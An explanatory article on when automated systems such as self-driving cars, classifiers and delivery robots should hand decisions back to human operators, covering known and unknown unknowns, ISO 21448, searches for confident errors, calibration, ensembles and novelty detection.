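# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in automation: when a system should hand a decision back to its operator

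## Handing a decision back, and the two kinds of limit

Many automated systems work under the supervision of a person who can take over. A car steers itself along a motorway while its driver sits ready, an autopilot holds an aircraft's course while the pilots watch the instruments, and a program sorts medical scans and passes the difficult ones to a radiologist. Designers expect these systems to meet cases they cannot handle. Sometimes the system detects such a case and can hand the decision back, but sometimes it fails without any sign, and the person finds out late or never.

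The *operator* is the person who supervises the system or answers its requests: a driver, a pilot, a clinician, a remote assistant, or the user of a software agent. A *handover request* is any signal from the system for the operator to decide or take control. Writers on driving call it a takeover request or a transition demand, and writers on medicine and machine learning call it referral or deferral. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions the designers built the system for, such as motorways in dry weather. The *fallback* is what the system does if nobody responds, such as stopping in a safe place.

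*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that the common phrase "human in the loop" covers two different arrangements. When a colleague keeps someone in the loop, that person receives information. In the control loops that the engineer Thomas Sheridan drew, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out to the machinery, so a human in that loop can change what the machinery does. Only someone who can send such instructions can answer a handover request.

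### Who watches the road and who responds

The usual reference for driving is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. Its scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide the work between car and person in different ways.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the surroundings the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, whether or not the car gives a warning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring in slow motorway traffic.

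At Level 3 the car does all of the driving within its operating domain. Its sensors and software monitor the road, so the person doesn't have to, but the person must respond to a "request to intervene". An early SAE summary, *automated driving*, defines this as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The table of roles reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* also lists a duty to be receptive to failures in the vehicle's systems that affect how it drives.

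A Level 4 car also does all of the driving within its domain, but it has to cope if nobody answers. In the wording that Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reprints, Level 3 rests on the expectation that the driver will respond appropriately, while Level 4 holds "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately". The two levels therefore differ in whether safety depends on a person's response. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 edition allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the car at Level 4, so the presence of an alert does not separate them.

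### Four outcomes

In any field, a case can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the system would have decided correctly on its own and whether it handed the decision back to its operator.

| | The system asks | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The system would cope | False alarm: the operator steps in needlessly | Normal running |
| The system would fail | Known unknown: the operator gets a justified request | Unknown unknown: a miss, which the operator meets as a silent failure |

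A *false alarm* is a handover request in a case the system would have handled correctly, and a *miss* is a failure to request a handover when one was needed. A *known unknown* is a case that the system identifies, while running, as one it may not handle correctly. An *unknown unknown* is a case that it handles wrongly while its own signals indicate no problem.

Two crashes illustrate the bottom row. The first was an airliner that went down in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker) quotes the French investigators, who concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, which left the flying to the crew. The equipment had detected that something was wrong, but that was not enough to save the aircraft. The second was a Tesla that crashed in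 2016 after its automation failed to identify a truck. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses that crash as an example of what can lead to a *silent failure*, in which the automation fails without explicitly alerting the driver. The cause may be a malfunction, a limit that the system does not detect, or a misclassified object on the road.

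The boundaries between the table's cells are not sharp. When a request arrives, nobody can yet tell whether it is justified or a false alarm, because the system has registered only doubt. Some misses, too, are not unknown unknowns. If a system registers 30% doubt about a case and its designers have set the *threshold*, the level of doubt above which it asks, at 40%, the operator hears nothing, but a lower threshold would have produced a request. With an unknown unknown, the system registers no such doubt, so the designers cannot catch it by lowering the threshold.

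The number of false requests depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that lie beyond the system's competence. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives an example from advertising. A firm wants to find web pages with hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of the web. Its classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, correctly labels 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its figures fit only 95% accuracy.) If one page in a thousand has hate speech, a random sample of 20,000 pages includes about 20 such pages. The classifier misses one of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages.

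The same arithmetic applies to requests for help. If one case in a thousand is beyond a system's ability, and its self-monitoring is right 95% of the time for both the cases it can handle and those it can't, the operator receives about 1,018 requests in 20,000 cases. Only 19 of them, fewer than one in fifty, are justified.

### Unknown to whom

A hazard is always unknown to a particular person or system, and authors differ about which one they mean. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) distinguishes between what is unknown to the engineers who design a vehicle, to the vehicle as a whole, and to each machine-learning model inside it. A model that has learned only traffic signs cannot detect pedestrians, but the vehicle can if another of its models does. Suppose a vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects a pedestrian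 whom the cameras miss. If the software gives the cameras priority, the vehicle may ignore that pedestrian. Madala and Do call this an "unknown known", because the vehicle had the information but did not use it in its decision.

In another of their examples, engineers know about snow but leave it out of a car's training because it seldom falls in the region where the car will drive. When it does fall, the car meets a condition that its software either cannot process or ignores.

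Other hazards are obvious to the operator but unknown to both the designers and the system. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, describe an image classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to sort by colour alone. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Designers who had overlooked the gap in the training pictures would have no reason to expect the error, but anyone who looked at the photograph would see a dog. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (2018) uses the term "unknown knowns" for things that are outside the machine's scope but known to the human decision-maker. Madala and Do use the term differently.

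Safety standards for automated driving mostly reflect the engineers' point of view. As Madala and Do explain, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to enlarge the known, harmless group and shrink both hazardous ones. This is useful, but moving a scenario from "unknown" to "known" on the engineers' list does not by itself enable the car to detect it. When to hand a decision back depends on what the running system can detect, because that system has to make the request.

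### From a Pentagon briefing to software

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002. A reporter had asked him whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, since some reports said there was no direct link. According to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), he answered that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. People in American weapons procurement had used these phrases since the 1960s.

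Attenberg and colleagues put the remark at the head of their paper and gave it a measurable meaning. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. Known unknowns are then the cases with a low score, and unknown unknowns are those with a high score and a wrong answer. They objected that the standard ways of choosing cases for people to check favor those with the lowest scores, and so lead the checkers away from confident errors. They paid people to hunt for confident errors instead. Lakkaraju and colleagues later narrowed the definition of a known unknown to cases where the answer is wrong as well as low-scoring. This excludes low-scoring answers that prove right, although in operation they would still have produced a request to the operator.

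Beggs and Tucker define a known unknown as an event that the designers expected in rough outline and wrote software to handle, such as a car that joins a race after the start. An unknown unknown is an event that the designers did not expect and for which no software exists. Neither definition refers to confidence.

This engineering definition and one based on what the system detects can classify the same event in opposite ways. Beggs and Tucker describe a controller with several modes, each suited to one kind of situation: open track, close traffic, or an imminent collision. The software gives every mode a score between 0 and 1 for how well it describes the present state. If no mode scores above a set minimum, the software can detect that the situation is outside what its designers planned for. It can also detect a contradiction, when two modes that the designers never expected to hold together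 both pass the minimum, as when a radar contact could be either a hostile aircraft or a civilian one. Where no mode fits, Beggs and Tucker suggest running the least bad one under cautious orders and warning people to intervene if the system does not soon return to a mode that fits. Such an event is an unknown unknown by their definition but a known unknown in the table's terms, because the system has detected trouble and can alert its operator.

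### Whether every confident error counts

Machine learning researchers still disagree about how broadly to define "unknown unknown". *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses the term for every case that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that this ignores what a confidence score is for. A classifier is well *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, it will get about 100 of them wrong, as its stated confidence predicts. Researchers usually set the cut-off for "high confidence" at 0.65 when there are two possible answers. Under the broad definition, 35% of the cases exactly at that cut-off would be unknown unknowns even if the classifier were perfectly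 calibrated.

Maurer and Bennette look instead for overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If 250 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, that is 150 more errors than the stated confidence implies, and the excess points to a blind spot. They measured this gap in four classifiers trained on biased data. Two that sorted sentences about films were most overconfident when their confidence was fairly low. The other two were most overconfident when their confidence was higher. One of these was trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, and the other was trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures that included no black cats. The second pattern is more troublesome for a handover, because high-confidence answers go through without a request to the operator.

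The objection seems right about the overall count, but a good average can hide a blind spot. Suppose the classifier of cats and dogs gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 100 are wrong, and all 100 are white dogs. Its confidence is exactly right over the whole set, but it may be wrong on every white dog. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors from biased training data cluster in particular regions like this rather than occurring at random. So calibration has to hold within the groups that matter, and people can't test it in a group they haven't thought of.

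The distinction also affects the remedy. A designer can reduce errors that occur at the stated rate by raising the confidence threshold. If one error in ten is too many, the system can ask the operator whenever its confidence is below 99%, though this causes more false alarms. The higher threshold would not catch a white dog misclassified with a score of 99.9%. The operator gets no warning of either kind of error when the score is above the threshold.

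### What a request can cover

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates the usual arrangement with a photograph that may or may not show a cat. A person checks the photograph only if the model is uncertain. A handover request can therefore protect only against known unknowns, however early or well worded it is.

At Level 2 of driving automation, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and is the defence against a truck that the car has not detected. At Level 3, the person must answer requests to take over and respond to vehicle failures, but does not have to look out for that truck. At Level 4, safety does not depend on the person. To protect against unknown unknowns, people have to look for blind spots before release and later check decisions that the system did not flag as uncertain. Any operator who is still watching also has to be prepared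 for failures that trigger no alert.

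## Finding the system's limits before it is used

Designing a system to hand decisions back to its operator starts with identifying the cases it can't handle. The designer already knows some of these and can list them, but has to search for others, with no clear point at which the search is complete. Each limit then needs a safeguard, such as the system's own sensors, the operator, a mechanical stop, or a rule that keeps the system out of the places or weather that cause the problem.

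### Writing down the operating domain

The description of a system's operating domain should state the system's known limits. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a common format for this description, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). ISO's 2022 draft groups the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers junctions, temporary structures, and the road's type, shape, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

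The designer then states which conditions are included, which are excluded, and which are allowed only when another condition is met. A motorway system's description might include dual carriageways, exclude snowfall, and allow rain only at speeds below 80 km/h. Rainfall would have to be given in millimetres per hour, because "light rain" is too vague for an engineer to test or a sensor to detect.

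ISO 34503 does not cover how a vehicle should monitor these conditions. So for each condition in the description, the designer has to ask whether the running system can measure it and, if not, who will.

A single limit for the whole domain can also be too crude. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model tolerates before its planned path goes wrong. One noise limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. If the car requested a handover whenever noise passed that limit, many of the requests in those four scenarios would be false alarms. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe failures, because two disturbances can cause the same average error while one causes severe failures far more often.

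### The four areas of ISO 21448

A description of the operating domain includes only the conditions its writers thought of. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses conditions they missed. It concerns hazards in vehicles where nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard calls the underlying weakness a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstance that exposes it a "triggering condition". The weakness may be in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign, or in performance, for example if a sensor has limited range.

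The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The goals in this table follow the plainer wording of the previous edition (ISO, 2019).

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: improve the system or restrict its use, so that scenarios move to area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 4: no action | Area 3: search with reasonable effort, and move each scenario found to area 2 |

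A scenario can move through three of these areas, as an example from the 2019 edition shows. The software detects a skateboarder as a pedestrian but rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. Until somebody thinks of skateboards or meets one in a test, the scenario is in area 3. Once somebody does, it moves to area 2. Engineers can then add emergency braking that relies on separate sensors and software, and if this works, the scenario moves to area 1. The same edition tells designers to consider wrong outputs that a component reports with high confidence, since the rest of the system may ignore low-confidence ones.

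The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in their summary of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it does, so removing fifty rare scrapes from area 2 could reduce risk less than removing one common way of hitting cyclists. Engineers can assess known scenarios one by one, but for unknown ones they need statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. A common benchmark, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), is the risk from a competent human driver.

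For scenarios in area 2, ISO lists several remedies: changing the system, restricting its functions, handing over authority to the driver, and guarding against foreseeable misuse. The standard gives less help with the numbers needed to choose among them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that, for Level 3 and above, the standard suggests breaking a risk target for the whole vehicle down into performance targets for components, but is vague about how. A designer who knows how many serious events per million hours are tolerable still doesn't know how many pedestrians the camera software can be allowed to miss, or how many of those misses the driver can be expected to catch.

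Scenarios in Area 3 can be unknown for two reasons, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains. A scenario may contain a factor that nobody has listed, or it may be an untried combination of listed factors, such as glare, a wet road and a car cutting in. Computers can search the combinations, but the number grows quickly. Twenty factors, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. An unlisted factor can be found only if somebody thinks of it or encounters it.

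### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues turned this search into a paid game. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to find web pages that a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed.

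At first, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for the judges, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. When the researchers began showing the classifier's verdict immediately, workers looked for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech. Some submitted random web addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task by type of error. When workers were searching for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier had flagged. The researchers also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that an error made at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and one made at 75% earned less.

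For comparison, people also did the usual check, inspecting a random sample of pages spread evenly across the range of confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages checked for hate speech and 16% of those checked for adult content. Among the workers' submissions, the error rates were 27% for hate speech and just over 25% for adult content. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence.

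The rates do not reflect equal amounts of work, because a worker could try many pages and see how the model classified each one before submitting one. The kinds of errors the workers found are better evidence for the method. When the researchers trained a new model on some of these errors, it classified the rest well, so the errors followed patterns. The same model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' errors. The two methods had found different weaknesses, and a team that used only the usual random sample would have missed most of the patterns the workers found.

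### Searching with a fixed budget

Workers in this game had to come up with cases that exposed the blind spots themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues let an algorithm choose the cases and asked people only for the correct labels. The algorithm needs no access to the classifier's workings or training data. It starts from the cases the classifier has confidently put into a class where mistakes are serious. In the experiments, it could request labels for 20% of these cases.

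The algorithm first sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and attaches a short description to each group. In a collection of cat and dog pictures, three of the groups turned out to be white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. It then has to divide the labelling budget among the groups. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose between slot machines that have paid well and others he has hardly tried. After checking one case from each group, the algorithm always goes next to the group with the highest value of

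m + √(2 ln N / n)

Here *m* is the average reward from the group so far, *n* is the number of checks in it, and *N* is the number of checks overall. A confident error gives a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for the labelling. The square-root term is large for groups with few checks, which makes it less likely that the algorithm stops checking them too early.

Suppose ten checks in group A have found four errors and two checks in group B have found none. Leaving out the labelling charge, A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next check goes to B. If three more checks in B find no errors, B's score falls to 1.04 and A's rises to 1.14, so the next check goes to A. Each check removes a case from its group, so the full method also gives less weight to older results as the group empties.

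The researchers tested the method on 10,000 sentences about films, 10,000 objective or subjective sentences, 50,000 Amazon reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They judged each search by how far its total reward fell short of the best possible. Their rule for choosing groups beat all the other bandit rules on three of the four collections, but a standard rule did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the complete method also beat random selection, selection of the least confident answers, and two methods that picked the cases least like the training data. It checked few white cats, which the classifier had seen in training, and many white and brown dogs, which the classifier had not.

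This success depends on the errors clustering, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assume, and on the recorded features distinguishing the clusters. Otherwise no algorithm can do better than blind search. The algorithm can also choose only from cases already collected, so if none of them are white dogs, the algorithm will not find that blind spot, however large its budget.

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using the group descriptions to decide when to withhold the model's prediction: whenever a new case falls into a group where the search has found confident errors. The system could then pass the case to its operator, even though the model's confidence is high.

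### Making confident errors doubtful

Later work combined the two approaches. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, an algorithm generates simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident answers, and workers look for cases where a rule fails. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), also retrained the model and measured the effect on its confidence.

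The researchers trained a classifier on about 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on about 1,000 that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. It could only label the new objects as birds, zebras or trains. For each confident answer, the researchers listed the most similar photographs twice, first using the features the classifier relied on and then using the nouns in descriptions by five people. If the first list for an aeroplane shows birds and the second shows aeroplanes, the answer is suspect. In each round, the researchers took the 100 photographs whose lists differed most, labelled them from the descriptions and added them to the training data.

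At the start, wrong answers about the three missing classes had an average confidence of 0.785, compared with 0.678 for wrong answers about the familiar classes. When the researchers added only photographs from the missing classes, this gap closed by the second round, and accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth. In a separate run, they added the photographs picked out by the comparison, and the gap closed by the ninth round, with accuracy reaching 82% in the tenth. The second run is the better guide to practice, because the first requires designers to already know which classes are missing.

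Some errors remained after retraining. In the last round of the slower version, wrong answers about the formerly missing classes made up 10.5% of the total, down from 51%, while wrong answers about the original three classes had risen from 2.8% to 5.7%. But the model had become less confident in its wrong answers about the missing classes, so the operator would now receive requests for many cases that the system had previously decided alone. For the same number of selected photographs, the slower version also found more confident errors than the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. That comparison doesn't count the work of describing every photograph in the test set, which people had to do before the selection could begin.

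### From errors found to errors nobody has met

Relabelling helps mainly with blind spots that a search has already reached. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tried to go further by starting with an automated search for failures. A program alters words or letters in a text without changing its meaning and records which changes make the classifier confidently wrong. In one case, replacing "sad" with "dejected" led a classifier to rate a gloomy message as positive with 94% confidence. A person or a larger language model then writes down a likely cause of the error, proposes a different cause that might produce other errors, and writes new training examples for both.

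The table shows how many confident errors BERT, a small language model, made on texts with altered words. The comparison method, relabelling, corrects the errors already found and trains the model on them.

| Task | Before | Relabelling | Examples by a language model | Examples by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| Is a film review positive? | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
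| Does a sentence answer a question? | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |

People did far better than the language model on the first task but made the results worse on the third, which several of them had misunderstood. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible verse, which the language model had missed. The 168 participants cost $1,072, and the language model cost $46 for the same amount of material. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old in 2025, so current ones may well do better.

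Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within about one percentage point throughout. The same program altered the texts for both the search and the final test, so the gains in the table show only that the classifier became harder to mislead with that kind of alteration.

### What an empty search shows

At some point a search stops finding anything new. ISO 21448 includes, as one example of a target, an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If hazardous events occur at random with a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To rule out a rate of one event in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, the run must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 30,000 hours without an event. Such a run shows how rare hazardous events are, but gives the team no information about what they would look like.

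The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of use. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that nobody can fully specify an open environment such as a public road, and that the environment changes after the design is finished. A list of limits that was complete in spring could be out of date by summer if a new kind of scooter appears on the streets. A team can show where and how thoroughly it searched and what it found, but it cannot show that the list is complete. ISO 21448 therefore also requires monitoring after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the original risk estimate was accurate.

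### Assigning the limits of a delivery robot

Suppose a firm runs small delivery robots on a town's pavements. They travel at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and one remote operator supervises ten of them. The firm has looked for the system's limits and found five.

| Limit | What catches it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On roads with a 50 km/h limit, cars arrive from beyond the sensors' range | Exclusion from use | The map shows these roads in advance, and the robot can't react to a car it can't yet detect |
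| The wheels slip on ice | Exclusion from use | The forecast gives hours of notice, and the robot would slide under remote control too |
| Mud covers the camera | Detection by the system | It can happen at any moment, and the robot can measure the loss of contrast, stop and ask |
| A crane lifts loads above an open pavement | Detection by the operator | The way ahead looks clear to the robot, but a person can recognise the danger in a picture |
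| The sensors miss glass doors and thin chains | Physical safeguard | The robot registers free space and sends no request, but a bumper switch can cut the motor on contact |

The first row is based on how far a car travels while the robot crosses. If the robot has to travel 8 metres to clear the road, it needs 5.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 74 metres in that time. The robot's sensors are reliable only up to 60 metres, so it may set off in front of a car it has not detected. On a 30 km/h road, a car at the limit covers 44 metres, and one speeding at 40 km/h covers 59, just within sensor range. The firm can therefore allow crossings on 30 km/h roads, though with little margin for speeding.

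The crane is the hardest case to assign. An operator with ten robots will not happen to be looking at the right picture, and the robot's confidence is too high to trigger a request. The firm has to force the check, for example by making each robot stop at every building site on the town's list of street works until the operator has looked at the picture. Because this check depends on location, it works however confident the robot is, but it fails if the site is missing from the list.

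The robot needs a speed limit as well as a bumper, because a faster robot could hurt someone before the bumper's switch had any effect. A 40-kilogram robot carries 45 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second and 180 joules at twice that speed.

Some of these measures also protect against hazards that the firm has not found. The bumper stops the robot against a glass door and any other solid object at bumper height that the sensors miss. Keeping the robots off fast roads avoids every hazard on those roads, listed or not. The contrast check gives much less of this protection because it responds only to a poor picture. However, excluding fast roads means that customers on the far side of a 50 km/h road get no deliveries unless the robot can find another way round.

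## Giving the system a measure of its own doubt

The delivery robot can alert its operator to a muddy camera because it measures contrast. Most limits have no dedicated measurement like this, so the system needs a more general signal of doubt. Engineers have tried using the model's own confidence, the spread of answers among several models, the similarity of a new input to the training data, and a second sensor or program that checks the first.

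### Confidence and calibration

A classifier produces a confidence score along with every answer, so this signal takes almost no extra computation. The model computes a raw score for each label it was trained on, and a formula called softmax converts these scores into shares of 100%. The formula raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the robot's classifier computes raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "lamp post" for a shape ahead. The shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest share is the confidence score, and the robot requests a handover if it is below the threshold.

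Low confidence flags ambiguous cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle. It can miss anything outside the list of labels, because the system always divides 100% among the labels it has. Given a sheep, it has to divide the 100% among pedestrian, cyclist and lamp post, and if the sheep's features match one of these, that label may get nearly 100%.

Designers can correct a system's confidence scores for familiar kinds of cases. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, did this for a classifier of EEG recordings, which trace the brain's electrical activity. They set aside recordings with known answers, compared the classifier's confidence with the share of answers that were right, and fitted a curve to convert the first into the second. Their system then withheld any answer with a corrected confidence below 60%.

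Calibration comes in weaker and stronger forms, depending on how finely one groups the cases before checking. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, write the condition as

f_y(x) = P(y | Φ(x))

Here Φ is a rule that sorts cases into groups, and f_y(x) is the probability the model gives to answer *y* in case *x*. The model is calibrated if this probability equals the share of cases in *x*'s group for which *y* is correct. With a single group, the condition is very weak. If 30% of all scans show a tumour, a program that answers "30%" for every scan meets it, but can't identify which scans to refer. If every distinct input has its own group, only the true probabilities meet it. Engineers usually group cases by the model's confidence score, so a model can pass the check and still be wrong about every white dog.

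Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how likely the model is to be right, and a handover helps only if the operator would do better. Under the ideal rule that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse, the system defers when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its best answer. If the model is 70% likely to be right about a scan and the radiologist 60%, handing over the decision makes an error more likely. The system therefore has to estimate which of them is stronger on which cases, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it must divide the cases into finer groups as the person becomes more expert. It can't do this at all where the person relies on information that it can't observe. A doctor may know that a shadow on a patient's lung is an old scar, but the software can't determine from the image that this doctor would read it better.

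### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of models that do the same task but differ in some way, such as the random settings from which their training began. The spread of their answers provides information that a single score does not. Suppose two models each give one scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour, while for another scan the first model gives 99% and the second 1%. The average is 50% for both scans, but the models' answers differ only for the second.

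To separate the two situations, engineers use entropy, *H*, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the answers. For two answers it is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 at certainty. The measure of disagreement is

H(average of the answers) − average of each model's H

The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first scan and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the second. The first scan is ambiguous to both models, perhaps because the image is blurred, and more training might not help. The training data didn't settle the answer for the second scan, so the models learned to answer differently. An operator could be useful in either case, though if the first scan is blurred, the right action may be to take another picture.

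Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, use agreement between models as a signal of how reliably software outlines polyps in medical images.

Models in an ensemble agree too often when they are too alike. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compares a plain ensemble with one designed for more variety. It measures each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The more varied ensemble raised AUROC from 0.812 to 0.843 for unfamiliar images that resembled the training set, and from 0.858 to 0.892 for very different ones.

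Variety of this sort doesn't remove a blind spot that all the models learned from the same data. Models trained only on pictures of black dogs may all agree that a white dog is a cat. More data of the same kind can make this worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible settings for its last layer, much like a very large ensemble. The disagreement among these settings came from a shortage of familiar data, so as they added training examples, the range narrowed and the classifier became worse at spotting unfamiliar images.

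### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A novelty detector, which researchers usually call an out-of-distribution or OOD detector, compares each new input with the training data. One common kind works on features, the list of numbers into which the inner layers of a classifier convert a picture. It measures how far the new picture's features lie from the average for the nearest class. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

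(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where *z* is the new list of features, μ the class average, and Σ a table of how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's usual spread, squares it and adds up the results. A difference of 6 contributes 9 if the usual spread is 2, but 36 if it is 1.

Another kind of detector uses a generative model, which learns what the inputs look like without labels. Bomatter and Gouk tested one called Signal in the Noise. Its model has learned to turn random noise into EEG recordings, and the detector reverses the process. A familiar recording turns back into ordinary random noise, while an unfamiliar one produces output that fails a statistical test for such noise.

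Their main experiment used a hospital collection of recordings from more than 2,300 people. The classifier labelled two-second stretches as normal or abnormal, and was trained on recordings with 100 measurements per second. The researchers resampled the test recordings at 200 per second, which made them unnaturally smooth as input to the classifier. This kind of mismatch is common in practice. The novelty detector separated the altered recordings from the originals with an AUROC of 0.989. The classifier's confidence gave an AUROC of only 0.383, because it tended to be higher for the altered recordings.

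The table gives the share of recordings that the system decided itself and its accuracy on them.

| What triggers a handover | Original recordings only | Originals and altered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% decided, 80.5% right | 100% decided, 67.5% right |
| Low confidence | 88.1% decided, 83.8% right | 89.2% decided, 69.3% right |
| Unfamiliar input | 98.5% decided, 80.8% right | 49.5% decided, 80.7% right |
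| Either | 86.9% decided, 84.1% right | 43.7% decided, 84.1% right |

The mixed set held one altered recording for every original, so the drop from 80.5% to 67.5% implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the altered ones, little better than a coin toss. The confidence check let most of the altered recordings through. The novelty detector removed nearly all of them but did almost nothing to reduce errors on ordinary recordings. The confidence check did reduce those errors, except at the very top of the confidence range, where accuracy fell again.

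Unfamiliarity and error are therefore different properties. Recordings from a new hospital's equipment may look unfamiliar even though the classifier reads them correctly, so a novelty detector raises false alarms. An ambiguous recording from the usual equipment may look familiar and still be misclassified. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards, because a high score for spotting novelty can give a false impression of safety. The choice of test also changes which detector looks best. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found in *ImageNet-OOD* that when the aim was to catch failures, complex detectors did about as well as the plain confidence score, or worse.

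### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that confidence and feature distance are the wrong tools for detecting novelty. Confidence measures whether the model is unsure which of its labels to choose, and feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from outside the training data.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could flag dogs as unfamiliar. It scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier didn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

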